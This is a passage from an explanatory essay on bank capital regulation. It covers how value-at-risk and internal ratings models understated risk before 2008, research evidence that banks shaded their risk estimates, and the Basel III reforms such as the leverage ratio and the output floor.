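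For some of these slices, UBS bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses, which its analysis of past prices suggested would be enough, and then counted the position as fully hedged. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of such a slice with protection against the first 3%. If the price falls by 2%, the hedge covers the whole loss, but if it falls by 20%, the bank loses $200 million and recovers only $30 million. A model that counts the position as fully hedged shows zero risk in both cases.

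UBS also lost money on simpler holdings. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reported that UBS's foreign exchange and cash division had a portfolio of $25 billion to $30 billion of AAA and AA securities, 95% of it backed by American assets. The division accounted for about 10% of the $18.7 billion loss, or roughly $1.9 billion, which is 6% to 7.5% of the portfolio. If the prices of such a portfolio usually moved by 0.1% a day, the VaR charge would be about 2.2% of its value. For a $25 billion portfolio, that is about $550 million, less than a third of the loss.

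Diversifying across several kinds of American debt protected UBS less than the bank expected. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008) described how the crisis spread from subprime mortgages to the rest of the housing market and then to securities backed by car loans, student loans, aircraft leases and credit card debt.

The models were only part of the problem. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* summarised the bank's account that its investment bank relied on VaR, which proved "inappropriate", but was also too focused on profit, and that senior managers did not demand proper risk assessments from the teams that bought mortgage securities. In 2007 those teams were asking for higher limits while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime. Managers could have heeded the warnings and refused, whatever the VaR figure, but a low VaR made refusal harder to justify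 because the teams were taking very little risk by the bank's official measure.

UBS lost another 20.9 billion Swiss francs in 2008, and the Swiss National Bank set up a fund to take up to $60 billion of UBS's troubled securities, a limit later cut to $39.1 billion. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*, published by Risk.net, quotes the bank's admission that "our balance sheet was too large". A limit on total assets would have addressed that problem, which a VaR limit did not.

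### Why VaR gave so little warning

If a bank's 99% value-at-risk model is correct, losses should exceed its estimate on two or three trading days a year. UBS and Deutsche Bank each disclosed more than ten such breaches for 2007, enough for the red zone of the Basel backtest, and dozens for 2008.

The penalty for too many breaches was small compared with the error in the model. Suppose a bank has 30 breaches in 250 days, or 12% of days. If its daily results follow a bell curve, its reported VaR is only about half the true figure. The Basel multiplier rises from 3 to 4, so the bank holds about two-thirds of the capital that a correct model would have required. Breaches can also understate the problem, because a security that nobody trades shows no daily losses until the bank revalues it, and then shows a very large one.

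One cause of the breaches was that the models were estimated from short, calm periods. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, noted that a market risk model might use less than five years of data and a credit model 20 to 30 years, which they called "barely a crisis cycle". A large bank's trading models could contain several million estimated parameters. With so many parameters and so little data, a model can fit the past closely by reflecting chance features of the period rather than lasting patterns. Haldane and Madouros compared this with research on choosing investments, in which a sophisticated method needed more than 3,000 months of data, around 250 years, to beat dividing the money equally.

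Short histories also make models slow to react. Suppose a bank uses the third-worst result of the past 250 days as its VaR, and a market suddenly becomes five times as volatile. After the first very large loss, the third-worst result is only the old second-worst. After the second, it is the old worst. The estimate jumps only after the third very large loss.

The capital charge responds even more slowly because it uses an average over sixty trading days. If the one-day VaR of the desk from earlier sections doubles from $10 million to $20 million, the desk's charge rises from about $95 million to about $111 million after ten days, and reaches about $190 million only after sixty. The bank would then need to find the extra $95 million when it has probably lost money and other banks are also trying to raise capital or sell assets.

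Ratings introduced a different error because they are opinions about how likely a borrower is to repay, while VaR is about how far a price can fall. An AAA security can lose 20% of its price without missing a payment if investors fear that it will miss some later or if they need cash. The agencies had also based their ratings on years in which American house prices had not fallen nationwide. Any bank whose model relied on those ratings repeated the agencies' mistake, and a separate validation team would not have found it by checking the calculations.

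The rules also assumed that a bank could sell or hedge a position within ten days. Under the square-root rule used to calculate the ten-day figure, the 99% VaR for a year of about 250 trading days is about 15.8 times the one-day VaR. The Basel charge, with its multiplier of 3, was about 9.5 times the one-day VaR. A bank that needed a year to sell its CDOs therefore had a charge equal to 60% of its one-year VaR. That is before allowing for fat tails, a volatile market or a model that underestimated the one-day VaR, all of which the multiplier was also supposed to cover.

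### Risk-based ratios and leverage as predictors of failure

Banks that later needed rescuing looked healthy on the official measure. At the end of 2007, RBS had a total capital ratio of 11.2% and HBOS, another large British bank, had 11.1%, compared with a minimum of 8%. Both banks needed government money within a year.

Haldane and Madouros tested whether a simpler measure would have done better. Their sample was about 100 banks worldwide with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. They counted as failures the 37 that went into resolution (a managed wind-down or takeover) or needed government intervention, and compared the banks' Basel capital ratios before the crisis with their leverage ratios, which are low when leverage is high.

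The Basel ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly. The failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, about the gap between leverage of 25 to 1 and 19 to 1, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. The result held after allowing for economic growth and lending growth in each country. The market value of a bank's shares divided by its total assets was a better predictor than the leverage ratio, with about ten times the explanatory power of the Basel ratio.

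The result is strong evidence against relying only on the risk-weighted ratios of the time, but much weaker evidence against Basel II's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Basel II was not yet in force in 2006, so banks reported their pre-crisis ratios under Basel I. The speech describes large banks as likely to use complex internal models for regulatory capital. They did so for their trading positions, but not yet for most of their loans.

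Haldane and Madouros also ran the test on about 8,500 US banks with insured deposits. Most were small, and 442 had failed since 2007. This time the risk-based ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio had no statistically significant effect. They offered two explanations. US banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets, and a risk-based ratio would reflect this. Alternatively, small banks make simpler loans whose risk is easier to measure. The first explanation would apply to any country that adopted a leverage limit, so a measure might predict failure less well once regulators enforce it.

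They then tried predicting failure among the small banks from five indicators together: capital, the share of loans overdue, costs, profits and liquid assets. When they fitted the model to random samples of 100 banks and tested it on others, it did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With samples of 1,000 it beat that assumption but still did worse than liquid assets alone. Liquidity, the problem that brought down Northern Rock, therefore also seems to have helped predict failure at much smaller banks.

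Later research mostly finds that whether the leverage ratio predicts bank failure better than the risk-based capital ratio depends on the bank's size. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators, such as leverage or loans divided by deposits, often beat complex ones at predicting which large banks would fail. Their paper came from the same research project as the Haldane and Madouros speech, so it is not independent support. *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition*, published by the UK's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, notes that few studies have tested the leverage ratio.

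The Clearing House, a trade group of large banks, ran its own comparison of the two ratios as predictors of failures in the crisis and concluded that the results showed the flaws of the leverage ratio, according to American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*. The group's members had an interest in that conclusion, because they were objecting to a US leverage requirement set at twice the internationally agreed level. Still, the leverage ratio ignores how risky a bank's assets are, a flaw the Basel Committee recognised in 1988. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) argue for using both ratios because each targets a different vulnerability, and the evidence from large and small banks fits that view better than it fits replacing one with the other.

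### Bad loans, short-term funding and off-balance-sheet vehicles

Defenders of the models can point out that none of the 442 small US banks that failed used internal models to set their capital. Those banks failed mostly because they had lent too much to people and property developers who couldn't repay. Northern Rock's problem was short-term funding, and a bank with the same funding would also have run out of cash under Basel I.

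Off-balance-sheet vehicles did a great deal of damage, and risk models played no part in it. A bank would set up a separate company to buy mortgage securities and fund it with commercial paper, short-term debt that investors renew every few months. To reassure those investors, the bank promised to lend to the company if they stopped buying the paper. Basel I required no capital for a promise that lasted a year or less. A bank therefore needed $800 million of capital to hold $10 billion of corporate loans itself, but none if it moved them to a vehicle and made a 364-day promise. Basel II would have required capital for many of these promises, so adopting it sooner might have helped in this case.

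Hall traces how the damage spread. When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, banks had to keep cash ready to honour their promises. They also didn't know which of their trading partners had losses, so they became reluctant to lend to one another, and Northern Rock needed that lending. British banks had fairly little direct exposure to subprime mortgages, so the American mortgage problem reached Northern Rock mainly through other banks' promises and their fear of lending.

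This defence is stronger for the IRB approach than for VaR. Bad loans became a crisis for large trading banks partly because those banks had bought so many securities backed by them, and VaR-based charges required little capital against such securities. UBS might have bought some of them anyway, since other banks under other rules did. But an 8% charge would have required $2 billion of capital for its $25 billion portfolio, slightly more than UBS lost on it.

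The Treasury Committee's later report *Banking Crisis* made a different criticism, that the whole Basel project had arguably "made things worse by distracting the attention of leading experts". This is hard to prove, because nobody knows what the experts would have done otherwise. But the Basel Committee spent the five years to 2004 negotiating over default probabilities and correlations, and when Northern Rock ran out of cash, there was still no international minimum for how much cash a bank should hold.

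## Do firms bend their risk models in their own favour?

The losses of 2007 and 2008 showed that many banks' models were wrong but didn't show why. A bank can understate its risk because its data came from good years or because it wanted a low answer, and a supervisor looking at one bank's figures usually can't tell which. Economists have since found ways to distinguish these causes by comparing many banks.

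### Three reasons for a low number

Suppose two banks each lend €10 billion to companies. One reports an average risk weight of 60% and the other 45%, so at an 8% minimum they need €480 million and €360 million of capital. The second bank may have safer borrowers, in which case the rule is working as the Basel Committee intended. Its borrowers may instead be about as risky, but its analysts used data from different years and honestly arrived at a lower figure. Or it may have deliberately lowered its estimates to reduce its capital requirement.

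These explanations lead to different predictions:

| What to compare | Real difference in risk | Honest difference in method | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of PD for the same borrower | The same | Different, in either direction | Lower where a low figure saves capital |
| Defaults in later years | In line with the estimates | Sometimes above, sometimes below | Mostly above |
| Interest the bank charges | Follows its estimates | Follows its estimates | Higher than its estimates justify |
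| Estimates after the bank loses capital | No change | No change | Lower |

The first comparison works because PD is a property of the borrower, not the loan. Loan contracts usually treat a default on one debt as a default on all of them, so every bank that lends to a company is estimating the same probability.

Any one of these tests can mislead, so the most convincing studies use several. A recession can push defaults above an honest estimate, and a bank may charge a high rate because the borrower has no other lender.

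### Same borrowers, different estimates

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013) compared credit risk weights at more than 100 large banks. Among the 67 banks with the necessary data, average risk weights ranged from 11% to 62%. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights to real differences in what the banks held, and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors.

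The Committee's "up to" figure is an upper limit. The Committee also calculated the same 67 banks' average risk weights under Basel I, which no bank's model could affect, and these had a correlation of 0.70 with the Basel II weights. Squaring that gives 0.49, so the broad mix of assets can account for about half of the variation in the Basel II weights. The upper limit also includes differences within each type of asset, and the Committee warned that nobody knows the "true" risk to check it against.

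For a cleaner test, the Committee gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies, and asked for their estimates of PD and, from banks on the advanced approach, LGD. Banks answered only for borrowers they had exposure to, so the estimates were ones they used in practice. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, and their LGD estimates differed especially widely. For many governments, the middle half of the LGD estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Governments rarely default, so banks have little data for estimating these losses. For the same exposure, a bank that assumed an LGD of 20% would need less than half as much capital as one that assumed 45%.

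The Committee then assumed that each bank reported a capital ratio of 10% and estimated how that ratio might change if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the median of all the banks. For 22 of the 32 banks, it would move by no more than one percentage point. Of the other ten, two would lose more than a point and eight would gain more than one, so those eight had been more cautious than their peers. The largest fall would be 2.2 points, to 7.8%, which is below the 8% minimum, and the largest rise would be 1.8 points.

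That is fairly reassuring about the largest borrowers. But if most banks shade their estimates by the same amount, the median is wrong too, and comparing banks with one another won't reveal it. The list also covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending, and rating agencies publish grades for more than half of the companies on it. A bank would find it easier to shade its estimates for borrowers that outsiders know less about.

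The Committee visited 12 of the banks and heard innocent explanations for some of the outliers. Some banks had applied estimates from medium-sized companies to very large ones, and others had used judgement to adjust their loss-given-default estimates because they had too few defaults to rely on data alone.

The Basel Committee had run a similar test on trading positions in January 2013, in which 15 banks calculated risk for the same hypothetical portfolios. A second round that December broadly confirmed the results, and the Committee found that banks' figures typically varied more for more complex positions. European supervisors still run such comparisons. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers VaR figures for hypothetical portfolios and includes an analysis of outliers.

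Firestone and Rezende's *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013) came closest to finding no manipulation. It looked at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together to one company under one contract. Nine large US banks gave very different probabilities of default to the same loans, but only a few were systematically high or low, and most of the differences looked like noise. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traced disagreements within syndicates partly to different credit models and unequal access to private information, and partly to banks' incentives. Honest differences in method are therefore common, and disagreement between two banks is not enough to show that either is shading its estimates.

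### The same company under two rules

Germany's move to Basel II created something close to an experiment. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved each bank's models one portfolio at a time, over a period of up to five years, so a bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimated probabilities of default (PDs) and others still on the standardised approach. Banks reported PDs for both, but the PDs for the standardised loans did not affect their capital requirements.

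Behn and colleagues compared the PDs that these banks assigned to the same company in the same year. PDs were 22% to 29% lower for loans under the IRB approach, where they determined capital, than for loans that had not yet moved to it. The gap remained when they controlled for differences between banks in each year. For an unsecured loan at the median PD of 0.38%, correcting the gap would raise the capital requirement from 5.19% of the loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

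Real differences in risk can't explain the gap, because the borrower is the same. Honest differences in method might, since the approved portfolios used different models from those still awaiting approval. But the approved models should have given more accurate estimates, because banks had to begin with portfolios for which they had good data and experience, and these models were in fact better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers.

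Estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were further from actual default rates on IRB loans than on standardised loans. The average PD on IRB loans was 1.8%, while the share that defaulted within a year ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. On standardised loans the average PD was 2.6% and the default rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. The recession might explain part of the shortfall on IRB loans, but the same banks' estimates for their standardised loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The difference between the two sets of loans was still 1.0 percentage point in 2012, when the German economy had been recovering for three years.

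The errors were largest, in proportion, where the banks reported the least risk. Behn and colleagues split the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and recalculated the capital using actual default rates:

| Reported PD | Actual defaults as a multiple of reported PD | Capital on reported PD (% of unsecured loan) | Capital on actual defaults (% of unsecured loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
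| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

In the safest group, the reported PD matches a rating of Aa3 on Moody's scale, while the actual default rate matches Ba1, which is below investment grade. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more than they had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. The safest group accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

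The €34.7 billion is a rough figure. Sorting loans by the bank's own estimate puts the accidentally low estimates into the lowest group, so even an unbiased but imprecise model would underestimate defaults there. But such a model would overestimate defaults in the highest group, where these banks' PDs were also too low. The figure also relies on default rates from a few years that included a recession, while a PD is supposed to be a long-run average.

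The interest rates are harder to explain innocently. A bank that believed its IRB borrowers were safer would charge them less, but the average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on standardised ones. The rate was higher on IRB loans even for the same company in the same year. The register doesn't record interest, so Behn and colleagues inferred it from repayment patterns and company accounts, but could do so for only 11,759 observations (one loan in one year). The inferred rates closely matched actual ones where they could compare them. Lenders also had reason to charge more, since final loss rates on IRB portfolios were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher.

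Basel II's use test should have caught this mismatch, but the German supervisors did not see the interest rates on individual loans.

The banks underestimated risk on new loans rather than marking down the risk of existing borrowers, which supervisors would have noticed. When an existing loan moved to the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, its estimated probability of default (PD) hardly changed. Among IRB loans, PDs fell further short of actual default rates for loans made in the 12 months after the reform than for loans made in the 12 months before. The shortfall was about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. Loans under the standardised approach showed no such difference.

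A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some of the inputs were matters of judgement, such as how well a company's managers run it. A loan officer who leaves out a bad impression of the managers lowers the estimated probability of default without changing the model. Behn and colleagues suggest this as one possible way to lower the estimates, though their data don't show anyone doing it.

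### Banks that are short of capital

Another way to look for shading is to compare banks by how much they gain from it. A bank with plenty of capital saves little by reporting a lower PD, while one near its minimum may avoid having to raise money from shareholders or cut its lending. There is no reason to expect honest model errors to grow when a bank's capital runs low.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that different banks reported for the same syndicated loans in the United States. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held after allowing for lasting differences between banks, so it doesn't just come from some banks being habitually optimistic. In an earlier working version, Plosser and Santos reported that across a portfolio the gap in estimated probability of default could be as large as one percentage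 point. That could raise the Tier 1 ratio (which counts only the best-quality capital, mainly equity) of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33%. At that extreme, a bank with a ratio of 9% would report 12%.

The risk estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices than those of well-capitalised banks. Poor models alone could explain this, but not why the estimates tended to be too low.

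This fits Firestone and Rezende's finding that only a few of nine banks were consistently out of line. If a few weak banks bias their estimates in their own favour and the rest are merely imprecise, an average across many banks will still show a link between estimates and capital.

In German data, Behn and colleagues also found lower PDs at banks with lower capital ratios when they compared IRB loans to the same company in the same year. PDs were well below actual default rates at banks with capital ratios below 9.9%, and slightly too high at banks with ratios above 16.7%. Banks that earned more of their income from lending reported lower PDs than banks with large investment banking businesses.

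Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, used a broader measure, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets. They followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries that won approval to use the IRB approach, over a period that VoxEU's *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* gives as 2004 to 2010. The ratio fell once supervisors approved a bank's models, even after allowing for changes in the kinds of assets the bank held.

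A fall in risk weights after approval is weak evidence by itself that a bank has bent its model, because Basel II was meant to lower the charge on safe assets and banks with safe assets had the most reason to apply. Northern Rock's mortgage weights fell sharply on approval, but no one showed that it had understated its PDs. In the German study, corporate loans on the standardised approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%. Putting the banks' own PDs for those loans into the IRB formula gives 59%, but loans already on the IRB approach averaged 49%. This suggests that the formula explains less than 3 points of the nearly 13-point gap, and the rest comes from lower PDs, other estimates and differences in the loans.

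Mariathasan and Merrouche's stronger evidence is that the decline was largest at weakly capitalised banks. They argued that better risk measurement alone could not explain this. In their column they called the work only a first step towards separating accidental underestimates from strategic ones.

For trading, the equivalent of a default is a breach of the bank's VaR. In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) used data from the United States, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013 to test whether banks have more breaches after their equity falls. They treated the gap between a bank's actual and reported risk as the sum of model error, for example because markets turned out more volatile than the model predicted, and deliberate understatement. Deliberate understatement should depend on the bank's incentives, which they measured by its equity as a share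 of its assets.

When a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more breaches in the next quarter. The first draft of *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014) estimated that a fall of one standard deviation led to three times as many breaches.

Suppose a desk's 99% VaR starts out correct and its daily results follow a bell curve. If breaches then triple, from 1% of days to 3%, the VaR it reports is about a fifth too low. Over a full year, the desk would expect seven or eight breaches, which would raise the Basel multiplier from 3 to 3.65 or 3.75 and cancel almost all of the capital saving. The bank gains in the months before the multiplier rises, when a bank short of capital most needs the saving.

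Market turbulence could also explain why banks have more breaches when they lose equity. It reduces a bank's equity and, because VaR models react slowly, causes more breaches even at an honest bank. Begley and colleagues partly addressed this by using a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of understating risk changes abruptly, since there is no reason to expect market turbulence to change at the same point. They found that the incentive still mattered, and that under-reporting was greatest when the whole financial system was under stress and at banks with large trading businesses.

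A bank can also understate its VaR without entering a false number. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on how banks build their VaR models, including the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data. Each choice systematically changed the reported risk, and banks with little equity tended to pick the less conservative options. This makes honest modelling hard to distinguish from deliberate understatement, because a supervisor can find each choice defensible even when the bank picked the combination for its low VaR.

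### Hard-to-check loans and stretched supervisors

Banks seem to understate risk more when detection is less likely. Plosser and Santos found a stronger link between capital and risk estimates for large, risky and opaque credits. In Germany, the gap was smaller for companies with a published credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's PD with the agency's grade. But only 0.1% of the companies in the German sample had a rating, so this is weak evidence at most.

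The two studies don't entirely agree about which borrowers are most affected. German banks understated risk by the largest proportion for companies with the lowest PDs, where the formula is steepest and a small cut in PD saves the most capital. In the American data, the effect of low capital was greater for risky loans. Both findings could be right, since the German study measures the gap as a proportion of the PD and the American study looks at how the gap changes with the bank's capital. A bank might also have two motives for choosing which loans to understate, saving the most capital and avoiding checks by picking loans that nobody can check.

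The evidence on whether banks with more freedom bend their models more is weaker. Under the advanced approach, where German banks also supplied LGD and exposure estimates, risk weights tended to be lower and actual losses higher than under the foundation approach. The sample was too small for Behn and colleagues to establish this after controlling for the borrower and the bank. They also found that larger banks reported somewhat higher PDs for the same company, which goes against the idea that the biggest banks bend their models most. Larger banks may have easier ways to save capital, such as through their LGDs or trading models.

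Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell more after approval in countries where the law gave supervisors weak powers and where supervisors had many IRB banks to oversee. Countries differ in many other ways, so a comparison of 21 of them can't settle the cause. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found a related pattern in reported capital rather than risk weights. During a European capital exercise in 2011, banks raised their reported capital by changing what they deducted from it, without adding equity or cutting risk. They did this much more in some countries than in others, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated this among their own banks.

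### Mistake or intent

None of these studies caught anyone deliberately reporting a false number, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud. They considered a less sinister explanation, the winner's curse. Suppose five banks with honest but imperfect models consider lending to the same company. The bank with the lowest PD offers the best terms and gets the business, so the PD in the register is the most optimistic of the five. Across thousands of loans, the recorded PDs will be too low even if no bank has deliberately lowered its estimates.

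The winner's curse probably played some part, because the German IRB banks increased lending most to companies that scored well on their models. But a bank that won business by being optimistic should have charged a lower interest rate, and IRB loans carried higher ones. The winner's curse also doesn't explain why banks with less capital had lower estimated probabilities of default.

Behn and colleagues also considered whether the rules made the models too rigid. Banks had to stick to approved models and couldn't override the results often without drawing attention, while loan officers could adjust interest rates whenever they learned something new. This could explain why interest rates predicted default better than PDs did. But if rigidity were the cause, the advanced approach should have worked better than the foundation approach, and the limited German evidence suggests the opposite.

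Supervisors missed the pattern at the time. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 IRB observations, but a supervisor validating one model at a time has far fewer and needs years of defaults to prove that an estimate is biased. German supervisors also had hundreds of models to check. Another possibility is that banks had captured the supervisors, since the large banks gained from the new rules and increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed on the standardised approach. The data fit either explanation. A European Central Bank review of 25 German banks' loan books in 2013 slightly supports the finding itself. The ECB made the banks add about €3 billion to their provisions for corporate loans, and banks with more IRB lending tended to need larger additions, but the correlation was only 0.33 and the sample was small.

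Behn and colleagues doubted that supervisors could fix the problem by writing the models themselves. Once any formula sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank has a reason to change which loans it makes and what information it records, and those changes make the formula less accurate.

Penalties might help if they were large enough. In *Banks Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) used hand-collected records of when banks revised their risk models and found that the existing penalties gave banks only weak reasons to improve their models and did not deter misreporting. Colliard, an economist then at the European Central Bank, argued on theoretical grounds for penalising banks that report low risk weights and then suffer abnormal losses. A supervisor applying that rule would not need to prove intent, which none of the studies managed to do.

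## What did bank regulators change after 2008?

After the crisis, regulators mostly reduced how much depended on a bank's own estimate of its risk, which helps whether the estimate is dishonest or merely wrong. The Basel Committee agreed the changes in two main parts, together called Basel III. The 2010 part required more and better capital. It raised the minimum for common equity, the most dependable kind, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and added a 2.5% buffer that a bank has to fill before it can pay dividends freely. The 2017 part dealt with the models. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) explains that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the peak of the crisis, and that the Committee's own studies had found worrying variation in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets.

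### The leverage ratio

The simplest reform is the leverage ratio, which requires a bank's Tier 1 capital (mainly equity) to be at least 3% of its total exposure. Total exposure is the bank's assets plus an allowance for derivatives and off-balance-sheet promises. It is not risk-weighted, so the bank's own risk estimates don't affect the requirement.

Suppose a bank has a £100 billion mortgage book with a risk weight of 15%, the figure that Northern Rock's models gave. Its risk-weighted assets are £15 billion, so the 8% rule requires £1.2 billion of capital. The leverage ratio requires £3 billion. The real gap is wider, because part of the £1.2 billion can be subordinated debt and none of the £3 billion can. If the bank refines its model and lowers the weight to 10%, the 8% rule requires only £0.8 billion, but the leverage ratio still requires £3 billion.

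On these two minimums alone, the leverage ratio is the tighter rule for any bank whose average risk weight is below 37.5%. A 3% minimum is still fairly loose, because it allows leverage of 33 to 1, about where Bear Stearns ended up, though it would have ruled out Northern Rock's 58 to 1. The Committee later added a buffer for the most systemically important banks, equal to half of their risk-weighted capital surcharge, so a bank with a 2% surcharge needs a leverage ratio of 4%. The United States went further and required a ratio of 5% for its largest bank holding companies and 6% for their bank subsidiaries.

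The main objection to a flat rule is that it encourages banks to hold riskier assets, as the Committee itself said in 1988. The mortgage bank above could swap about £26 billion of its mortgages for corporate loans with a 100% weight before the risk-weighted rule required more than £3 billion of capital. Up to that point, it would earn more interest without needing more capital. The usual reply is that the risk-weighted rule still applies and stops the bank from going further, so the two rules limit each other. This is a good argument for having both, but the bank still has an incentive to swap the first £26 billion.

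American banks made the same objection mainly about US Treasury bonds. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the ratio should be a backstop and not constrain low-risk business, according to Mondaq's *Vice Chair Bowman Talks Tailoring*. In November 2025 US regulators cut the extra requirement for the largest banks. For bank subsidiaries they capped it at 1%, for a total of 4%, Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reported. The regulators expected required Tier 1 capital to fall by less than 2% at the parent companies and by more at the subsidiaries. Opponents pointed to the bank failures of 2023. This was a fair objection, because Silicon Valley Bank failed that March after losing heavily on government-backed bonds, which carry almost no risk of default but lose value when interest rates rise.

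Basel III also introduced the first international minimum for liquid assets. A bank must hold enough of them to survive 30 days of withdrawals, and regulators set the share of each kind of funding that it must assume it will lose. For overnight loans secured by mortgage securities that nobody is buying, that share is 100%, compared with zero in the SEC's test at Bear Stearns.

### The output floor

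The output floor lets a bank keep its models but limits what it can gain from them. A bank has to calculate its risk-weighted assets both with its models and under the standardised approach, and the total from its models can't count for less than 72.5% of the standardised total. Suppose the standardised total is €100 billion and the models give €55 billion:

| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | Capital at 8% (€ billion) |
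|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | 100 | 8.0 |
| The bank's models | 55 | 4.4 |
| With the 72.5% floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |

The bank needs €1.4 billion more capital than its models suggest, and lowering its estimates further would not save it any. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, the floor caps the potential saving from models at 27.5%. A bank whose models give €90 billion can still save capital by lowering its estimates to €72.5 billion, so the floor reduces the incentive to do this only for banks already at or below it.

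The floor also applies to the whole bank, as the temporary floors in Basel II did. Suppose a bank's mortgages and its corporate loans each have €50 billion of standardised risk-weighted assets. If its models give €15 billion for the mortgages and €60 billion for the corporate loans, the total is €75 billion and the floor has no effect, even if the mortgage figure is far too low.

European banks objected most to the floor. Many of them keep low-risk mortgages on their books, while American banks sell theirs, and many of their corporate borrowers have no credit rating and so get a 100% standardised weight. A floor makes such a bank hold capital against risk that it may not have. It also brings back some of Basel I's "cherry-picking", because a bank at the floor needs no extra capital to lend to the weaker of two borrowers with the same standardised weight.

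The Committee responded by making the standardised weights follow risk more closely, for example by tying a mortgage's weight to the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. It also required banks to publish their standardised totals, according to *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*, an announcement from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. Investors can now see how much of a bank's capital ratio comes from its models, which Basel II disclosures did not clearly show.

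### The models that regulators withdrew

In some areas the Basel Committee decided that banks' models weren't good enough to use at all. The clearest case was operational risk, where many of the biggest losses after 2008 were fines and settlements for misconduct, which were hard to predict from a bank's past data. The Committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) sets out a single standardised method to replace the banks' own models.

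The new method bases the charge on a measure of the bank's income. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that, so a bank with €5 billion needs €720 million. Regulators then adjust this using the bank's average yearly losses over the past ten years, rather than its own forecast. If those losses averaged €48 million, the charge stays at €720 million, and if they averaged €96 million, it rises to about €894 million. National regulators may switch the adjustment off, and the EU and the UK have both done so. This makes the charge simpler, but a bank with large past losses then needs no more capital than a bank of the same size with small ones.

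The Committee ended the advanced IRB approach for loans to banks and to companies with annual sales above €500 million. These borrowers rarely default, so a bank has few losses to estimate LGD from. Banks can still estimate these borrowers' PD, but the Committee sets the LGD. It lowered the LGD for ordinary unsecured loans to companies from 45% to 40%. It also dropped the 1.06 scaling factor.

The effect on the €10 billion loan book used earlier, with a PD of 1%, depends on how the bank calculated its requirement before. An advanced bank that had estimated an LGD of 30% needed about €522 million of capital under Basel II, including the scaling factor, and now needs €657 million. A foundation bank needed €783 million and now needs €657 million, which is 16% less. If either bank reports a PD of 0.5%, the formula gives €495 million. With a standardised weight of 100%, the output floor would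 then raise the requirement to €580 million if the loan book were the bank's only exposure.

The Committee set new minimums for the estimates that banks may still make themselves. The lowest permitted PD for a company rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. Even at the new minimum, the formula requires only about €140 million of capital for €10 billion of such loans with an LGD of 40%.

In January 2010 the SEC returned to standard charges on illiquid mortgage securities, but approved broker-dealers could still use VaR for the rest of their net capital calculation. In 2019 the SEC raised these firms' minimum tentative net capital from $1 billion to $5 billion and their minimum net capital from $500 million to $1 billion.

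Defenders of models argue that removing them from capital rules destroys information, because a bank that no longer needs a model for its capital will spend less on it. They have a point, especially about rare events that few people would study unless required to. The worry seems weaker for ordinary lending, since a bank needs estimates to price its loans. The German evidence on biased estimates even suggests that a bank's estimate of the probability of default may become more accurate when no capital depends on it.

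### New tests for trading models

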